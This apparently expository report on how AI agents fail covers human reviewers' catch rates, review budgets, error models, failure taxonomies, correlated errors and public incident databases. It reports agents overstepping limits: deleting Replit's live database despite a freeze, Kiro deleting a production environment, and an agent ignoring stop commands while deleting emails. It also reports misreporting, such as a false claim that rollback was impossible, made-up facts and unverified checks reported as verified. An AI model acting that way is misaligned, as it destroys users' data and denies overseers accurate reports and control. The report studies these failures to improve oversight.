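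| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Explanation with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best but took the longest. The ranking is tentative because each display came with different tasks and the gap between 39% and 65% is six judgements. Participants' comments help explain the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because a plan can look sensible even when a step was badly executed. Participants liked seeing the assumptions, and two used them to find errors.

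In the final study, the researchers linked a specification to the agent's full record and compared this new display with the standard one. Each participant used each display to judge four answers, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the standard one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the whole gain came from correct answers that they judged wrong, which fell from two to none.

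Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer did so faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds on average instead of 271. But the display also made participants who accepted a wrong answer more confident, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the display's green ticks contributed to this. A tick appeared beside every requirement marked complete in the agent's record, even if the record was wrong.

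The airline could still use a list of assumptions. An approval prompt that includes "no special assistance carried over" gives an employee a chance to notice the missing wheelchair request. But the researchers wrote their lists by hand, and software would have to identify an assumption before it could display it.

### How much work people must review

Since nobody can check everything carefully, a company has to decide which work to check. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment), a method from the company Scale AI, estimates how much review a given agent needs to reach a target success rate. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tried it on 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Answers in which the agent stated high confidence went through unreviewed, and the rest went to a clinician. The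 success rate of the pair is then

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the success rate among those, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right.

The researchers used half of the cases to set the confidence threshold and the other half to test it. An agent passed only if the lower end of the statistical range for R was at least 76%. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To pass, GPT-5.4 needed review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. For Sonnet 5, the result was

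R = 0.704 × 0.838 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

That is almost ten points above the target. An agent that reports only a few levels of confidence gives the company few possible thresholds, so the company may have to review more cases than the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and could pass only if the company reviewed every case. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents across a range of targets.

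The researchers assumed a value of 0.90 for h, and no clinician reviewed the cases. They partly make up for this by calculating the lowest h at which each agent would still pass, which is 0.68 for Sonnet 5 and 0.81 for GPT-5.4.

These values include answers that were already right before review, so they are not catch rates. Combining results from the two halves of the data suggests that Sonnet 5 was right in about 46% of the cases it sent for review. If clinicians never changed a right answer to a wrong one, they would have to correct about 40% of the wrong answers for the agent to pass, and about 82% to reach the assumed 0.90. People did not catch that many in any of the planted-error experiments. Clinicians who know that a case is doubtful may do better than people clicking through routine approvals, but a hospital would need to measure this before relying on it.

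A weak reviewer can put a target out of reach however much work the company checks. Suppose the airline's agent makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them wrong, and the airline will accept at most 20 uncorrected errors. Staff review the changes in which the agent is least confident:

| Changes reviewed | Errors among them | Errors left if staff catch 80% | Errors left if staff catch 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
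| 200 | 30 | 26 | 38 |
| 500 | 40 | 18 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 30 |

Staff who catch 80% of the errors in the changes they review can meet the target by reviewing half of the changes, but staff who catch 40% can't meet it even by reviewing them all. In that case, the airline would need a better agent, a better display or better-trained reviewers.

The table's figures also depend on the catch rate staying the same as the workload grows. Suppose the airline's staff caught 80% of errors when reviewing 500 changes but only 60% when reviewing 1,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would then leave 20 errors, while reviewing half would leave 18.

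The airline can measure its staff's catch rate by slipping wrong proposals into the ordinary queue and having the software cancel any that staff approve. Fifty planted errors would give an estimate accurate to within about 11 percentage points if the true rate is 80%. The planted errors should be rare enough that staff don't look for them, and should include omissions as well as wrong dates and fares. The airline should spread them across the working day, because an employee who catches most errors at nine in the morning may catch far fewer after fifty approvals.

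## How do errors start and spread within a run?

The simplest model of failure treats a task as a chain of steps. It assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability s, whatever happened before, so a run of n steps succeeds with probability

P(success) = s^n

Suppose the invented airline's agent gets 99% of its steps right. It would finish a ten-step booking change 90% of the time, but it would finish a 100-step job, such as moving a tour group to new flights, only 37% of the time. If it got 99.9% of its steps right, it would finish the longer job 90% of the time.

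Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to give the longest task an agent can finish at a target success rate:

n = ln(target) / ln(s)

With a target success rate of 50%, an agent can handle tasks of 69 steps if it gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 steps if it does so 99.9% of the time. A gain of less than one percentage point on a short test can therefore mean that an agent can handle tasks ten times as long.

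The model assumes that all steps are equally hard, that an error doesn't affect the chance of another, and that the agent never repairs anything. The last assumption is easy to relax. If the agent fixes a share r of its errors before they do damage, each step in effect succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − s)(1 − r)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and repairs half of its errors would finish the 100-step job 61% of the time. If it repaired nine errors in ten, it would finish 90% of the time, the same as an agent that made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. Agents do recover from some mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR read about 60 failed runs and found that newer models were much better than an early GPT-4 at adapting after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action.

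### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the chain model to METR's results, measuring task length in the minutes a person would need instead of in steps. Ord assumed a constant hazard: an agent that hasn't yet failed always has the same chance of failing in the next minute. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

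If the hazard is constant, the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the half-life, which is the length for 50% success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a half-life of 59 minutes, which implies 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR estimated 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. But METR reports that models' 80% lengths are generally four to six times shorter than their 50% lengths, so agents do worse on short tasks than a constant hazard predicts.

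Ord changed position in February 2026, after another analyst fitted a more flexible formula to the same data. It is equivalent to

P(success) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The hazard is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports values of around 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, the change matters a great deal:

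| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on four-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |
| Longest task with 99% success | 52 seconds | 3 seconds |

A third formula, the one METR uses, fits the data about equally well, but the task length it gives for 99% reliability is some 20 times longer than the falling-hazard formula's. Ord concludes that nobody yet knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability. An airline that needs such reliability can't work out that length from published results at 50%.

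The hazard may also appear to fall even though no task becomes safer as it goes on. Suppose half of the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard, and that the agent gets through each ten minutes of an easy task 99% of the time and each ten minutes of a hard one 80% of the time. It fails 10.5% of ten-minute tasks. It succeeds on 60.2% of 60-minute tasks and 57.1% of 70-minute tasks, so the last ten minutes appear to carry only about a 5% risk of failure. By the 60-minute mark, the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks, so the extra ten minutes mainly test it on easy ones.

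Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved the stronger result that, unless the curve of success against task length is steep, it is compatible with a falling, constant or rising hazard within each task. Albayaydh and colleagues make the opposite claim, that long runs fail more often than a constant hazard predicts because agents rarely undo early errors. This may be true, but success rates by task length can't establish it either.

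Running each task several times gives more information. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the hazard falls as a run continues, and signs that it rises for several leading models. This conclusion depends on the further assumption that the first steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short task.

Zhao tested that assumption with chains of simple calculations, in which each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. Qwen3-8B attempted each version eight times. It got the shared 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long version. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the shared steps of longer tasks.

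The longer lists of numbers in the prompt caused most of the effect on the first model, although they added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text). When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate result, its error rate returned to that of a short task. An airline might likewise split a large rebooking into smaller jobs and check each result before starting the next. The evidence is limited because both models are small and the calculations involved no tools.

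### How one error leads to another

An agent reads its own earlier output as it works, so a mistake can influence what it does next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, only 14% of runs would have contained a mistake by then.

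The researchers then replaced some of the earlier answers in the models' history with wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfectly accurate after a long, correct history, but planted errors still made them less accurate. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the most likely continuation of a text will continue a history full of mistakes by making more.

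Models that reason before each answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the history also helped, but telling models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and leading agents now reason before acting, so the basic form of the effect may matter less today. But reasoning did not protect the models in Zhao's experiment from the effect of longer inputs, and it may not protect an agent that records an error in a note or database and later treats it as fact.

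### The agent that waited 81 turns

In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe how the run went wrong:

1. The agent logged in to the company chat as an administrator. Instead of searching for Alex Turner, it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner".
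2. It wrote a message addressed to Alex but sent it to a different colleague.
3. It assumed that Alex had received the question and waited for an answer.
4. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still renamed.

The agent made the decisive mistakes in the first fifth of its 98 actions. Only two actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. Every later step would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question, so none of them looked wrong, but the error made dozens of them useless. The chain model doesn't account for this kind of error. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would have removed its false belief but left the account renamed.

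### Where errors entered in 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues, at Villanova University, examined 95 other failed runs to see whether this pattern is common. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents answer research questions, and seven came from a collection of mostly programming tasks. For each run, they recorded the earliest error that contributed to the final failure, how it spread, and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

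In the Who&When runs, the first such error came a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95 runs, 42% of first errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact, a search result or a check it had never performed. In 11%, an agent misread or ignored information.

Errors came earlier than the chain model suggests. In that model, if a run has 100 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, half of the failed runs have their first error by step 38. Early steps may be riskier because agents are choosing a plan and writing down what they take to be the facts. Failure may also make runs longer. If an agent goes wrong at step 17 and then waits for 81 turns, the error falls early in the run only because the waiting made the run so long.

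In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 60 of those 68 (88%), the agents could see the evidence but did not act on it. They never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and continued. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

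Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent that noticed it was repeating the same steps made a new plan based on the same false belief and soon began repeating them again.

These results come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents recover. If an agent had found and fully repaired its only serious error, the run would probably have succeeded and would not be in the collection. So the finding that no repair fully worked is partly a result of how the runs were selected. A comparison with successful runs would show how often agents use contrary evidence when they have it.

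A language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and no person has yet checked a sample of its records. The main check compares its annotations with the human labels in the Who&When collection, which mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude chose the same step in 40 of 88 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Its choice was within one step of the human label in 59% of all runs, but in only 45% of the long runs by one system, Magentic-One.

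Some disagreement is natural because the definitions differ. If an agent writes a wrong assumption into its plan and acts on it ten steps later, Claude should mark the plan, while a person may reasonably mark the action. The comparison gives some support to the finding that errors start early, but it doesn't test Claude's judgements about the type of each error or about whether an agent ignored evidence.

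The runs also come from collections published in 2025, so the systems are well behind current ones. The agents' actions had little effect outside the test, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. The runs therefore offer little evidence about cases such as an airline agent spreading an error to a passenger's booking or card.

A simple text search, which does not depend on Claude's judgement, found that a content filter had crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of the collection's 58 Magentic-One runs. In 25 of those 26, the scaffold then produced a final answer that no agent had written. The human labelers blamed an agent other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures.

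### What the taxonomies agree on

To compare failures across systems, researchers sort them into taxonomies. MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, covers systems in which several agents divide up the work. Cemri and colleagues built it in 2025 by reading runs from seven such systems on more than 200 tasks. It has 14 failure modes in three categories. Albayaydh and colleagues report these shares:

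| Category | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Failing to ask for clarification, drifting off the task, acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification and termination | 21% | Stopping too early, checking too little, approving wrong work |

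The people who applied the labels agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The shares describe the systems and tasks in that study, so an airline shouldn't expect the same mix. If the airline uses a single agent, some errors in the second category can't occur.

Albayaydh and colleagues drew on a wider range of work. They collected more than sixty error categories from 27 benchmark, taxonomy and audit papers covering 19 benchmarks, and merged them into six groups: faulty tool calls, failures to plan around several constraints, declining performance over long runs, poor coordination between agents, unsafe actions, and faulty measurement.

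The sources agree most clearly that agents make up missing details. Two taxonomies of tool errors include invented tool names or inputs. On NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of unclear requests, models tended to supply a plausible value when they should have asked a question. The agent that entered a fictional phone number in Apple's form did the same. Several sources also describe agents that lose track of the goal and repeat themselves, and others describe checks that approve bad work.

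Planning errors resemble the chain model, but with constraints instead of steps. An agent that can stay within a budget and can find a direct flight may still fail to find a direct flight within the budget. On TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning multi-day trips, GPT-4 met many individual requirements but produced a fully acceptable plan only 0.6% of the time. Later systems that used external programs to check plans reached about 65%.

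Albayaydh and colleagues see the overlap between independent taxonomies as evidence that their categories are sound, though they accept that another team might draw the boundaries differently. They match MAST's verification failures to their own category for faulty measurement, but this match is weak because an agent failing to check its work is a different problem from a researcher's benchmark having a wrong answer key.

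People can agree on what to call a failure without knowing what caused it. Claude also applied MAST's labels to the 95 runs and marked 44 of them as "incorrect verification". The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of those runs, made-up information in another 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a faulty task description in two. A stricter final check might help in all 44, but it would have to look for something different in each group. If the airline's agent approves a booking for the wrong date, its developers still need to know whether it misread the calendar, made up the date or received the wrong request.

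### Are errors random or systematic?

An agent's errors are random if it sometimes gets a task right and sometimes wrong, and systematic if it makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the two parts using a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part and variance is the random part. For a task scored as pass or fail, with success probability p, one version of the formula gives

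1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The steady and variable airline agents from the earlier discussion of consistency, which both succeed 80% of the time, show the difference:

| | Steady agent | Variable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Bias² | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.16 |
| Share of error due to variance | 0% | 80% |
| Failures that one retry would fix | 0% | 80% |

Hägele and colleagues ran models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The share of error that was random rose with the length of the models' reasoning or the number of actions they took. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent but similarly accurate. Larger models were more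 consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

The researchers asked whether very capable AI would fail by pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably, and they took the results as pointing to unpredictable behavior. But *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the random share of a model's error can be high even when the model makes almost no errors. The pass-or-fail formula supports this, because the share due to variance on a single task equals the success rate. If an agent is right 99% of the time, 99% of its error is random. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the experiments leave other conclusions open.

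In the comments on the first post, one of the paper's authors agreed that "coherence" was a confusing term, because the team had studied only whether errors are consistent across repeated attempts, not whether errors within one run are related. An error can persist throughout a run even when errors vary randomly between runs. For example, an agent that renames its account and waits 81 turns is stuck in that run, but it might find the right colleague if it started again.

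On METR's tasks, repeated attempts by one model at the same task usually had the same result. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83% of these sets of attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if only the length of the task had mattered. Most tasks were therefore either within a model's ability or beyond it, and retrying would have changed the result in relatively few cases.

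### When a retry helps

Averaging several attempts reduces random error but not systematic error. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with o4-mini on science questions. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they averaged, up to 32, and bias did not change.

A deployed agent also needs a way to tell which of its attempts succeeded. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a study of ten leading agents in which repeated attempts did not reliably improve performance, because the agents couldn't identify the successful one. An airline could compare each proposed booking with the customer's request before the agent changes anything. Hägele and colleagues note that repeated attempts are impractical when nobody can reset the environment between tries.

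If a retry is safe, starting fresh is usually better than telling the agent to continue, because the old record may contain the false belief that caused the failure. But a fresh start won't help if the error was in the instructions. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the first error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error.

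### When different models make the same mistake

A second model can correct the first one's systematic errors only if it doesn't share them. Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from multiple-choice tests, where researchers can count how often two models pick the same wrong option.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one set of questions with three wrong options each, models guessing at random would agree a third of the time. The actual agreement was much higher, reaching 97% for two closely related Llama models. Models from the same developer, with the same design or of similar size agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. A company that chooses the two most capable models as its agent and checker may therefore be choosing two that make similar mistakes.

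Studies of newer models and other subjects have found similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, a majority vote would score about 98%. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident errors, but it compared the models on only 46 questions, and one of its comparisons was not statistically significant.

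Some shared errors may be mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) looked at 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and in six of those seven the question or its answer key was faulty. Such cases were too rare to account for most of the agreement, but when nearly every model gives the same wrong answer, the answer key is worth checking.

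Suppose the airline has a second model work out each booking change independently and sends disagreements to staff. Both models are wrong on 50 of 1,000 changes (invented figures). The value of the second model depends on how many errors they share:

| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's wrong changes that the second model also gets wrong | 2.5 on average | 25 |
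| Agent's correct changes that the second model disputes | 47.5 on average | 25 |
| Error rate where the models agree | 0.3% at most | 2.6% |

If the two models' errors were independent, the airline could let changes through when the models agree. If the models share half of their errors and make the same mistake whenever both are wrong, agreement only cuts the error rate from 5% to 2.6%. The airline can measure the overlap by running both models on past requests with known correct outcomes. It should use its own tasks because multiple-choice tests limit the possible wrong answers and don't show how often two agents would make the same mistake in a booking.

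A checker that runs on the same model can still help if it is given more than the agent's summary. Wang and colleagues judged that an independent checker with access to the evidence the agents had ignored could have detected the error in 74% of the 95 runs. They did not rerun the agents with such a checker, and agents in 19 of those runs had already acknowledged the contrary evidence and carried on.

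## Which failures have been recorded, and how many remain unseen?

Most of the failures described so far come from tests, in which researchers chose the tasks. Public databases of AI incidents show what has gone wrong in ordinary use. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 of these incidents into 12 failure modes.

### How 695 incidents became 12 failure modes

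The researchers used the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database, which both collect publicly reported cases and link to the news coverage. On June 17, 2026, the two held 3,754 records between them. Building the taxonomy took three steps:

1. The researchers searched for incidents involving any of 98 agent products, incidents tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They found 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.
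2. They read the reports behind each record and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not involve an agent, 52 had caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 had not arisen between an agent and the people using or encountering it.
3. They described what had broken down in 200 random incidents, grouped the descriptions into modes, and revised the modes in more than sixteen rounds. They then labelled all 695 incidents, giving some of them several labels.

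Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include chatbots, voice assistants and Tesla's Autopilot, so they also recorded how much each system did on its own. In the 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person was involved in each of the system's contributions. In the other 242, the system led the work while people delegated, approved or watched.

| Stage | Failure mode | What goes wrong | All | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
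|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear role | People don't know that they are dealing with AI, or in what capacity it is acting | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance | They can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | They can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | They can't easily pause, redirect or limit it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
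| | Boundary violation | The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Undetected failure | Nobody notices an error before it affects later actions or people | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| | No timely intervention | The problem becomes visible too late to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| | Failed intervention | An attempt to stop the agent or bring in a person doesn't restore control | 42 | 25 | 17 |
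| | No effective repair | People can't undo or correct the result | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Behavioural drift | The agent moves away from its role or the user's wishes | 56 | 43 | 13 |
| | Overextended authority | Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | Users come to rely on the agent for support or judgement | 54 | 49 | 5 |

Boundary violations make up 38% of both low-autonomy and high-autonomy incidents in the corpus. The low-autonomy count is higher, at 170 against 91, only because the corpus contains more low-autonomy incidents. The two groups do differ in how often there was no time to intervene, which was the case in 22% of high-autonomy incidents and 1% of low-autonomy ones. In one incident that left no time to intervene, a coding agent deleted the production database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in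 about nine seconds.

All 12 failure modes occurred at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues conclude that lowering autonomy changes how a deployment fails, but not whether it fails. This goes further than their data allow, because a mode can occur at both levels and still be a hundred times rarer at one of them. They also concede that they developed the modes mainly from low-autonomy incidents, which partly explains why the high-autonomy incidents required no new modes.

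### Why the counts are not rates

A failure rate needs two numbers:

failure rate = failures / tasks attempted

The databases record failures but not total use, so they can't show how often a system fails. Pan and colleagues make this point about AI incident records in general, and want registries to publish how much each system is used, for example in hours of work or tool calls. Suppose one airline records 30 improper refunds in 300,000 conversations and another records 12 in 20,000 (all figures for airlines are invented). The second airline has fewer recorded failures, but its rate is six times as high.

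Press coverage also affects which failures enter the databases. Wang and colleagues warn that severe harm, consumer products and English-language reporting are probably overrepresented, while failures that companies catch internally rarely appear. Even the 152 incidents labelled as undetected failures were all noticed eventually, because otherwise nobody could have reported them. If an agent drops a wheelchair request and an airport employee quietly arranges the wheelchair, for example, the failure will never enter a database.

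The counts can't show a trend in safety either. The incidents span 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. Comparing the two groups therefore partly means comparing older systems with newer ones, and many more people began to use agents during this period.

### Replit's deleted database

Individual cases can still show what people could do when an agent failed. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the software company Replit. Although he had declared a freeze on changes, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then told Lemkin he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version, but he recovered it anyway.

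The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's answer. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its behaviour is itself generated text, and no more trustworthy than the agent's claim about the rollback.

Replit's chief executive announced separate development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases addresses the cause most directly, because it keeps the agent away from live data.

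### Amazon's Kiro outage

In December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their spending went down for 13 hours in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees told the newspaper that the agent had its operator's permissions and that nobody had required the usual approval from a second person.

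Amazon disputes this account. It blames a misconfigured role, which gave the engineer broader access than intended, and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also says the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

In both accounts, the access controls allowed too much. The accounts differ on whether the agent's choice was also a cause. An evaluator of the whole deployment would count this as a system failure on either account, because the permissions are part of the system. Amazon says it has seen no evidence that agents make such choices more often than engineers with the same access, but it published no figures on how often either group makes them.

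The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes both sides of the dispute, but the automatic classification below the description lists "AI" as the cause. Anyone who counted incidents by that label would miss the disagreement.

### The inbox that kept emptying

A director working on AI alignment at Meta watched an agent running in the OpenClaw scaffold start to delete her Gmail inbox in bulk. According to Wang and colleagues, she repeatedly told it to stop, but it didn't, and she later said, "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to get to her computer to end the program. By then the agent had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails.

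| Case | Could people see it happening? | Could they stop it? | Could they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | No, Lemkin found out afterwards | He had forbidden changes, but the agent made them anyway | Yes, although the agent said otherwise |
| Kiro | Customers saw only that the service was down | A second approval could have prevented it, but nobody required one | The service returned after about 13 hours |
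| Inbox | Yes | Only by ending the program on the computer | Not for the deleted emails |

Lemkin's freeze and the director's stop commands were both messages to the agent. Wang and colleagues describe a prohibition in a prompt as a request that the agent weighs against others and may not follow. A stop button that cuts off the agent's access to its tools would be more reliable. The invented airline could test such a button by starting 100 changes to dummy bookings, pressing it, and counting how many more go through.

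Some effects could not be undone even then. In another incident, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. An airline that lets its agent release seats faces the same problem.

### How many public incidents the databases miss

The overlap between two databases can help to estimate how many incidents neither contains. Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a later catch has marks. The estimate is

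total = (cases in A × cases in B) / cases in both

Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title. They found 20 in AIAAIC and 16 in the AI Incident Database, with six in both, which makes 30 distinct incidents. The AI Incident Database therefore contains 30% of AIAAIC's incidents. If it also contains 30% of all such incidents, the total is about 53 (20 × 16 / 6), and about 23 would be in neither database. With only six shared incidents, the estimate is rough, and any total from the 30 known incidents to about 70 would be plausible.

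The method assumes independence, meaning that being in one database makes an incident no more likely to be in the other. But both databases depend on news coverage, so a famous incident is likely to be in both and an obscure one in neither. This makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 incidents, of which 20 are famous and 80 obscure, and each database records 60% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Each will then have about 20 incidents, with about eight in common, and the formula will give 50 instead of 100.

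Searching by title can cause the opposite error, because missed matches make the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Editors may describe the same incident with "agent" in one database and "bot" in the other, so a shared case looks unshared. The Kiro outage, for example, is in both databases, and neither title contains "agent". The dependence on news coverage probably has the stronger effect, but the published figures can't settle this.

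The same formula gives a very different result when applied to the researchers' full search results. They found 979 records with only 29 duplicates, leaving 950 distinct incidents, and the formula implies a total of more than 7,000. That estimate could be too high, because the databases may cover different subjects or the comparison of titles and descriptions may have missed some duplicates. The databases are clearly incomplete, but we can't say by how much. Neither calculation covers failures that never become public.

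There is a firmer estimate of how many relevant incidents were in the databases but missed by the search. The researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 remaining records and found that 23 of them (8.2%) belonged in the corpus. This implies that the search missed about 228 relevant records, with a plausible range of roughly 140 to 320, so the corpus contains about three quarters of the relevant records in the databases. Because the sample was random, this estimate doesn't depend on the databases being independent.

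All 23 missed incidents fitted the existing 12 modes, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the taxonomy is complete for these databases. This raises the question of how much reassurance 23 cases can give, and the same kind of question arises whenever a test finds no failures.

### What a test without failures leaves possible

Suppose the airline's agent completes 300 test tasks without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 1%, so higher rates are unlikely. The general version is known as the rule of three:

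highest plausible failure rate = 3 / number of tests

The airline handles 10,000 tasks a day, so a 1% rate would mean 100 serious failures daily, and the clean test can't rule that out. To be similarly confident of at most one serious failure a day, the airline would need 30,000 tests without one.

The rule also requires testers to notice every failure. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed close to 40% of silent defects. If testers notice only 40% of failures, 300 tests provide as much evidence as 120 tests in which every failure is noticed. The highest plausible failure rate is then 2.5%, or 250 failures a day.

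For the 23 missed incidents, the rule gives 3/23, or about 13%. So as many as 30 of the estimated 228 missed incidents could plausibly need a new mode, even though none of the 23 did.

OpenAI used a stricter version of this reasoning to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, examined about 700,000 samples of real use of GPT-5.4 and found no new kind. They assumed that their automated audit might overlook a kind that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, a kind has to be common enough to appear 20 times on average before its absence means much:

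20 / 700,000 = 0.0029%, or about 1 in 35,000

The simple rule of three would have given about 1 in 230,000. Even the more cautious figure assumes that the audit never misses a kind of behaviour that appears ten times or more. The only evidence for this is that the audit found one fairly common behaviour when the researchers applied it to an earlier model.

### The chance that the next failure is a new kind

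Once an agent has failed many times, its failures contain information about the kinds still to come. If most kinds have occurred often, new ones are probably rare. If many have occurred only once, there are probably others that have not occurred yet. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts this into a formula:

chance that the next failure is a new kind = kinds seen exactly once / all failures seen

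Suppose the airline has recorded 200 failures of 15 kinds, and six of those kinds have occurred only once. The estimate is 6/200, or 3%, so about three of the next 100 failures would be of a new kind. The formula doesn't predict how much harm those new failures would do.

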